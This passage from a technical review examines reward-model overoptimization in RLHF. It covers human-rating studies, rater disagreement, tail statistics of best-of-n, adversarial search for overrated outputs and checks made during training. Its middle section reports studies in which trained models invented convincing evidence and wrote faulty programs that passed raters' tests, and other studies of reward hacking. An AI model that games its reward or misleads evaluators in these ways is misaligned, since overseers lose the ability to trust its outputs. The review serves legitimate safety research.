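The first large human studies mostly compared whole models instead of score bands. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries. To see how far a language model could be optimized against this reward model, they trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people compare the models' summaries with ones written by the original posters.

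Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people's preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted and then declined, until higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. One model in the series reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, far more than best-of-n can reach, since even best-of-2,048 has a divergence of only 6.6 nats. This experiment used an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about three-quarters as much data as the final one.

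Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge best-of-n summaries for n up to 2,048. With selection by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with selection by any of the reward models. At the same average reward, people rated summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally, although the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model.

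By the published counts, only 328 of the roughly 65,000 human comparisons used to train the final reward models included a best-of-512 summary. Of these, 52 compared it with the poster's own summary, and a win rate based on those 52 has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

In *WebGPT*, people preferred a 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time, and to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted human preference well for best-of-n with n up to 64. Nakano and colleagues expected it to overestimate quality at larger n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. Half of best-of-64 winners score below the 98.9th percentile, so the human comparisons mainly cover the top few percent of scores.

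### Calibration at high scores

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how well differences in reward score predicted people's choices. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted probabilities were very accurate on held-out pairs. However, the model picked the better answer less often when both answers had high scores, and its accuracy kept falling as the minimum score rose.

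Bai and colleagues gave three reasons that could together explain this decline. Excellent answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a reward model is right 88% of the time when two scores differ by 2, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A fairer test would compare accuracy on high-scoring and ordinary pairs with the same score difference.

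Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and the other only scored the results. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. Larger reward models were more robust. This test needs no new labels, but as they point out, the two reward models may fail in the same way.

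In direct comparisons, people also preferred the trained language model less often than the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues traced much of this gap to a difference between the training and test conversations. During training, the language model wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas human testers talked to the trained model throughout. When the reward model scored the testers' actual conversations, its predictions came much closer to their choices. A relabelling study should therefore compare scores and ratings for the same outputs. Otherwise, a change of setting may be mistaken for reward-model error.

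For best-of-n, people preferred larger values of n all the way to 64, the largest that Bai and colleagues tried.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because they had little training data there. For about five weeks, they retrained the language model and the reward model roughly weekly and had people compare the new model's replies. This added 22,000 comparisons, many between high-scoring replies. The final reward model chose the same reply as people in 74% of held-out comparisons from the original models, 70% from best-of-n selection and 67% from the weekly rounds. It was still less accurate on better replies, even after training on them.

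Labels on high-scoring outputs can still improve a reward model more than the same number of ordinary labels. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the original models and another on 44,000 drawn equally from the three sources. People clearly preferred the language model trained with the second reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds using a 7-billion-parameter gold model instead of human raters. In each round, the gold model labelled new outputs for 1,000 instructions. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters and the language model had 410 million. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, and keeping the labels from every earlier round worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds,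 and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The gold model applied the same standard throughout, so the experiment cannot show what happens when human raters make mistakes in every round.

Recent checks against people are often small or use random samples:

- *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares a reward model for robots with human ratings of 1,000 random test cases. The rank correlation was 0.42 when the reward model rated cases one at a time and 0.55 when it compared pairs. A random sample of that size contains about ten cases from the top 1%.
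- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human labelling throughout training infeasible. Two of its authors rechecked an automatic judge at 24 random evaluation steps and found an average error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average could come from small errors everywhere or from three very large ones.
- *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), on image generation, uses 30 prompts, with one of its authors judging each comparison once. A win rate from 30 comparisons has a 95% margin of about 18 points either way.

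*IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask questions about research papers, comes closer to the relabelling procedure. It generated 16 questions for each of 300 prompts, calculated best-of-n scores, and had annotators check whether the scores matched the questions' quality. The reward model agreed with human labels more than 70% of the time on each of three criteria. With 16 outputs per prompt, such a check can look no further into the tail than about the top 6% of scores.

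Even a small sample can expose a crude defect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Someone reading a few dozen of its top-scored outputs would probably notice the pattern. Defects that are rare or that look like good work are much harder to find.

### Disagreement between raters

Human raters often disagree, particularly about good outputs. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training comparisons. Even the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same optimized model. Raters agreed 73% of the time in *WebGPT*, while Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time.

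Raters' random mistakes flatten the plot of rating against score. If two raters make independent mistakes at the same rate and agree on a share A of yes-or-no judgements, the measured difference between score bands is the true difference multiplied by √(2A − 1). A true drop in quality of 20 percentage points would appear as a drop of about 13 points with 72% agreement, or about 11 with 65%.

Adding raters helps when their mistakes are independent. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. They measured 77%, which suggests that much of the disagreement in their data was probably random.

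### Rating scales with a top and a bottom

A rating scale also limits how much error people can report. On Stiennon and colleagues' seven-point scale, the best model's summaries received the top mark 45% of the time, so the scale could not rank nearly half of them against each other. Likewise, a useless summary and a dangerous one both get the lowest mark. In the pilot for *IntelliAsk*, ratings on a five-point scale clustered around two values, so they gave little more information than answers to a yes-or-no question.

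Pairwise comparisons have no maximum score, but they measure the quality gap poorly when one output is much better. If people prefer output A to output B in all 100 comparisons, the 95% lower confidence limit on A's win rate is 97%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's quality is then at least 3.5 units higher, but the results are consistent with any larger gap. Gaps of 5 and 10 units correspond to win rates of 99.3% and 99.995%, a difference that occasional careless clicks would hide. Adding up smaller gaps may not work either. Bai and colleagues note that if A beats B by 2 units and B beats C by 2, the implied gap of 4 between A and C may be wrong even when the first two are right.

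### Wrong answers that persuade raters

Adding more raters cannot correct a mistake that most raters make. Reward models learn from human choices, so they can learn to reward whatever misleads people. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge whether an answer's references supported each claim, without doing their own research. This made the task easier and more consistent, but they warn that it encourages models to pick one-sided references that raters will find convincing.

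Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Each comparison used 250 questions.

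| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rater error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it does not reflect a change in the model's accuracy. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than random guessing.

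The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models misled raters far less often.

These results come from 7-billion-parameter models and raters with little time. The programming reward was a simple rule that imitated raters' habits, not a trained reward model. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, so they did not show that raters make more mistakes in the higher score bands of a single model's outputs. That seems likely, though, when the reward model learned from similar raters, because selecting high-scoring outputs and training on the reward both favour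 outputs that appeal to those raters.

Such mistakes could hide overoptimization completely. Suppose 70% of ordinary outputs and 50% of top-scored outputs are correct, and raters approve every correct output. Suppose they also approve 41% of the wrong ordinary outputs and 65% of the wrong top-scored ones, the rates from the task-specific case before and after training. Raters would then approve about 82% of ordinary outputs and 83% of top-scored ones, so the plot would not show the 20-point fall in correctness.

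Taking a majority vote can make raters more likely to approve a wrong answer. If each rater independently has a 65% chance of approving it, a majority of three approves it 72% of the time and a majority of nine 83% of the time. Missed errors also make a sample with no rejections weaker evidence of a low error rate. If raters approve 70% of wrong answers, 300 approvals in a row show only that the error rate is below about 3.3%, instead of the 1% they would show if raters caught every error.

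People can be a better reference when they have more time. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions. A study could use quick ratings for most outputs and have experts check a random sample of the top band without a time limit, which would show how often the quick raters are wrong there.

### Fitting a tail to human-rated errors

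Stiennon et al., Nakano et al., Bai et al. and Wen et al. report win rates, agreement and error rates, but none of them fits a tail index to errors measured against human judgments.

Fitting a tail to the errors would tell researchers little if humans rated outputs on a fixed scale. As with right-or-wrong answers, the error would have the same type of upper tail as the score, which researchers can estimate without human labels. The labels would instead show how quality changes as the score rises.

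To find heavy-tailed errors that don't show up in the scores, people would have to measure quality in units without a fixed limit, such as the cost of repairing the damage from a bad output. They would also have to look beyond the top-scored outputs, because a rare destructive program with an ordinary score, like the one in the earlier example, would be missing from the top band and almost certainly from a random comparison set of a few hundred outputs.

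## Why the optimized tail is hard to sample in advance

Most of the measurements described so far start with outputs from one fixed language model. High-scoring outputs are rare under that model, so even a large sample contains few of the outputs that strong optimization against the reward model selects. Reinforcement learning also changes the language model, so the reward model's errors on later outputs can follow a different distribution from those measured at the start.

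### A limit on what a test of best-of-n can reveal

Gui and colleagues proved how little a defect in the far tail affects best-of-n when n is small. Take two calibration curves that agree everywhere except in the top share δ of scores. The best-of-n winner falls below that top share only if all n outputs do, which happens with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. In that case both curves predict the same quality. Otherwise their predictions differ by at most the range of quality, from the worst possible output to the best. The expected quality of the winner therefore differs by at most

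(range of quality) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

The table gives this limit for a defect in the top 1 in 100,000 scores.

| n | Largest possible change, as a share of the quality range |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06% |
| 256 | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

Quality can change by the full limit, for example when every answer in the top share is correct under one curve and incorrect under the other. A developer who sees no loss at best-of-256 has therefore learned almost nothing about best-of-100,000.

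A finite pool of outputs therefore can't establish how best-of-n performs when n exceeds the pool size. For any best-of-n curve measured up to that size, Gui and colleagues construct another that stays as close to it as desired over the measured range but eventually returns to the average quality of unselected outputs. With 256 answers per prompt, changing the top 1 in 25,600 scores is enough to do this while keeping the two curves within one percentage point of accuracy over that range.

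Adding prompts does not remove this limit. Gui and colleagues' test on MATH-500 used 256 answers to each of 500 problems, or 128,000 in total. About five of these should be in the top 1 in 25,600 for their problem, but ranking answers within pools of 256 cannot distinguish those five from the other 495 or so that rank first in their pools.

### Heavy tails in normal-looking data

A sample can miss a small heavy-tailed component in the same way. Suppose errors are standard normal, except that one in 100,000 comes from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The mixture is heavy-tailed because the Student-t component produces nearly all of the very largest errors. If error is independent of quality and quality is bounded, Gui and colleagues' proof shows that best-of-n eventually returns to average quality as n grows, however small the component's share. Halving that share only doubles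 the range of n over which the component's effect is guaranteed to stay below a given size.

A sample of 16,000 outputs, the size Kwa and colleagues used, has an 85% chance of containing no errors from the Student-t component. Any it does contain are probably of ordinary size. The Student-t component becomes the main source of errors only above about 5.3, and errors that large occur about once in 7 million outputs. A tail fitted to 16,000 errors would therefore describe only the normal component.

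Under a KL penalty, the heavy-tailed component's rarity does little to prevent optimization from exploiting it. In the earlier example with Student-t scores, raising the average score by 15 took a divergence of about 0.02 nats. If only one score in 100,000 came from that distribution and the rest were standard normal, the same increase would take about 0.03 nats. The required divergence grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, whereas best-of-n needs 100,000 times as many samples to find the same outputs.

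### Converting KL divergence into a number of samples

The KL divergence of best-of-n gives a rough scale for how far into the tail an optimizer might reach. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n if ties are negligible, and is at most that otherwise. The formula is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), the log-density of the winner's score quantile u, and follows because log u averages −1/n. For large n it is close to log n − 1, so a divergence of K nats corresponds to an n of about e^(K+1).

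| KL divergence (nats) | Matching n |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 60,000 |
| 13 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 1.3 billion |
| 30 | 29 trillion |
| 250 | 10¹⁰⁹ |

The largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues reached 10 nats, while Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily trained summarization model reached 250. Generating 29 trillion outputs for one prompt would take about 920 years at a thousand outputs a second.

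These figures are only a scale for comparison, because best-of-n uses all of its divergence to select higher scores, while training can use much of it on changes that hardly affect the score, such as wording. Small changes also add up over a long output. An average divergence of 0.03 nats per token comes to 30 nats over 1,000 tokens. But training can also reach further into the tail than its divergence suggests, as in the Student-t example.

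### Reward-model accuracy as the language model changes

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces overoptimization to the change in the language model's outputs during training. Developers normally fit the reward model to predict people's choices between outputs of the starting model. Once the language model changes, different reward-model parameters would best predict people's choices between its new outputs. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs can give the wrong parameters for later outputs.

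Ackermann and colleagues showed this loss of accuracy in a toy problem where each action is a point in a plane and the true reward has many peaks. A very small reward model ranked pairs of actions well under the initial policy (the rule that generates actions). Its accuracy dropped quickly as training shifted the policy toward other actions, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Their remedy reuses the old labels. In principle, it weights each labelled pair by the current model's probability of producing both outputs, divided by the starting model's. They tested it on Pythia 1B models trained to summarize Reddit posts, with a gold model as the judge. The win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% when they retrained the reward model twice during training.

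This is only indirect evidence about reward-model accuracy, which Ackermann and colleagues did not report for the language tasks. They had to flatten the raw weights almost completely because the weights vary so much. With their settings, no pair could receive a weight above about 1.002, although unlikely pairs could receive less than 1. At each retraining, they also switched the reference model for the KL penalty to the current model instead of keeping the original. In a single-run comparison, changing the reference model alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

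Even with exact weights, reweighting the labelled pairs will not reveal an error that training later exploits if none of the pairs contains it.

Labels on another model's outputs are not a reliable substitute for labels on outputs from the model being trained. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained three language models as reward models, one each on answers from Llama 3, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B was the model they would help train. All three improved on held-out answers from their own source, but the two trained on other models' answers brought no improvement on the downstream task. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on a stronger model's answers may learn their superficial features instead of what makes them good.

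Scores on an ordinary benchmark may also be poor predictors of how training will turn out. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models that suited the language model in training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model.

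### Searching for overrated outputs

Researchers can also search for rare errors and add them to the reward model's training data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores poorly. They counted an answer as a success if the target reward model preferred it to an ordinary answer but a judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they tested answers from a model trained for too long to maximize the target reward model's score.

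| Targeted reward model | Searched answers, human judges | Searched answers, DeepSeek-R1 | Searched answers, Llama 405B | Overtrained model, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

People judged about 50 samples per method, so the human figures are approximate. The three reward models had different weaknesses. Skywork gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored long answers highly even when they had gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

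Bukharin and colleagues then trained new reward models with about 1,000 added pairs, each marking an ordinary answer as better than one found by the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the new reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional reward models. The score on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so this benchmark would hardly have shown the difference.

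Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. It relies on disagreement between reward models, so it can miss errors that they share. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made results worse, possibly because the answers found by the search were too similar to one another. The method used about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

The experiments also show that an ordinary sample can mislead. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among the starting model's outputs (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among searched outputs. Someone who tested disagreement as a warning sign only on ordinary outputs would have concluded that it was useless.

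Later work reports further gains:

- Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator of faulty reasoning steps against a reward model that checks each step. Using this reward model to guide problem-solving raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average over the strongest alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem.
- *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) retrained reward models with a small number of discovered failures and made them more resistant to four kinds of altered text. The paper puts the extra data at 5%, although its dataset sizes imply 10%.
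- Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, combined several kinds of adversarial training. For reward models, this cut the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%, but the success rate of plausible word substitutions only from 99% to 97%. An AI judge preferred language models trained with the new reward models in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with the old ones in 39% to 43%.

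### Why searched errors give no tail index

A search can find large errors, but it does not measure how often they occur, and estimating a tail index requires that frequency. Bukharin and colleagues' 100% success rate is a share of searched answers, so it would be the same whether the starting model wrote such answers once in a thousand attempts or once in 10¹⁰⁰.

Researchers can calculate the starting model's probability of each answer they find, as Kwa and colleagues did for the result of their token search. But the chance of an error above a given size is the total probability of all outputs with such errors. A search finds only some of these outputs, so their combined probability is only a lower limit, usually far too low to be useful. If the log-probability averages −1 nat per token, an ordinary 300-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. Finding a thousand answers this improbable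 with the same defect would give a lower limit of about 10⁻¹²⁷, even though answers with that defect might be common as a group.

In principle, a searcher could correct for this by weighting each answer by its probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the search model. This estimate is valid only if the search model can produce every kind of large error. A few answers with very large weights would probably dominate the estimate.

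A failed search does not show that the tail is light either. Tamber and colleagues found that reward models can seem more robust than they are when the search is short, so a low success rate partly reflects how hard the researchers searched.

### Extrapolating from a fitted tail

Another option is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest sampled scores and extend it. If a share ζ of outputs score above the threshold u, the score that one output in N exceeds is

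u + (σ/ξ) · ((ζN)^ξ − 1),

or u + σ·log(ζN) when ξ is zero. Suppose a fit to the top 1% of 16,000 scores gives ξ = 0, with the range of ±0.16 calculated earlier. The table shows how far above the threshold the predicted score lies, in units of σ.

| ξ | Exceeded once in a million outputs | Exceeded once in 29 trillion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.16 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 9.2 | 26 |
| 0.16 | 21 | 420 |

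These predictions are about scores rather than quality, and they assume that the fitted law holds far beyond the data. A hidden heavy-tailed component would violate that assumption.

Gui and colleagues suggest a version that uses correctness labels. For each score s, a researcher plots the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers scoring above s. If error is independent of quality, the downward slope far out in the tail is λ, the rate that distinguishes normal, exponential and heavy-tailed errors. The plot separates error from quality but still shows the slope only where there are data. Gui and colleagues advise against extending a rising best-of-n curve beyond the pool size.

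### Measuring again during training

Errors that were too rare to sample at the start can become common once training exploits them. A developer can therefore keep checking the reward model on the language model's current outputs. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) while training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. Their reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. They calibrated this estimate beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. During training, they compared it with the answer key on 25,600 of Qwen's answers.

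The average gap between the predicted probability and actual accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge using the same model. The gap between reward and correctness stayed stable, with no sign of overoptimization. But in a separate run on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the reward averaged 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct.

Measuring the errors repeatedly requires a reference that stays reliable as the outputs change. The reward model's own score can't serve as that reference. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the language model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a gold model fell from 803 to 502. An answer key is a better reference where one exists.

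The checks must also be frequent enough to catch an error before it does harm. Agnihotri and Kapoor's training used 256 answers per step. If one answer in 1,000 had a serious error, a single step would include at least one about 23% of the time, and ten steps about 92% of the time. Average calibration could still look good, because errors that rare barely affect it.

### Labelling outputs from intermediate models

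Developers can also retrain the reward model on newly labelled outputs as training proceeds, as Bai and colleagues did roughly weekly. Sampling the tail this way can take far fewer labels than sampling it from the starting model. Suppose people check 3,000 outputs in each round and find no serious error, which puts the error rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the next round of training makes no output more than ten times as likely, the error rate after that training is below about 1%. After 14 such rounds and 42,000 labels, training could have made some outputs 10¹⁴ times as likely as at the start, enough to make a one-in-29-trillion output common.

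The calculation assumes a cap on how much each output's probability can grow, which a KL penalty does not provide. A KL divergence of only 0.1 nats between rounds would allow an error rate of 0.1% to rise to about 3.7%. The labels also cover only one training run, and another run might lead to different errors.

People must also recognize the errors, and they may miss those that the reward model learned from raters like them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model for part of this work. The language model compares higher- and lower-scored responses from several training steps and lists flaws that the reward model seems to favour, skipping those already penalized. This is cheaper than human labelling, but the language model can list only what it recognizes as a flaw.
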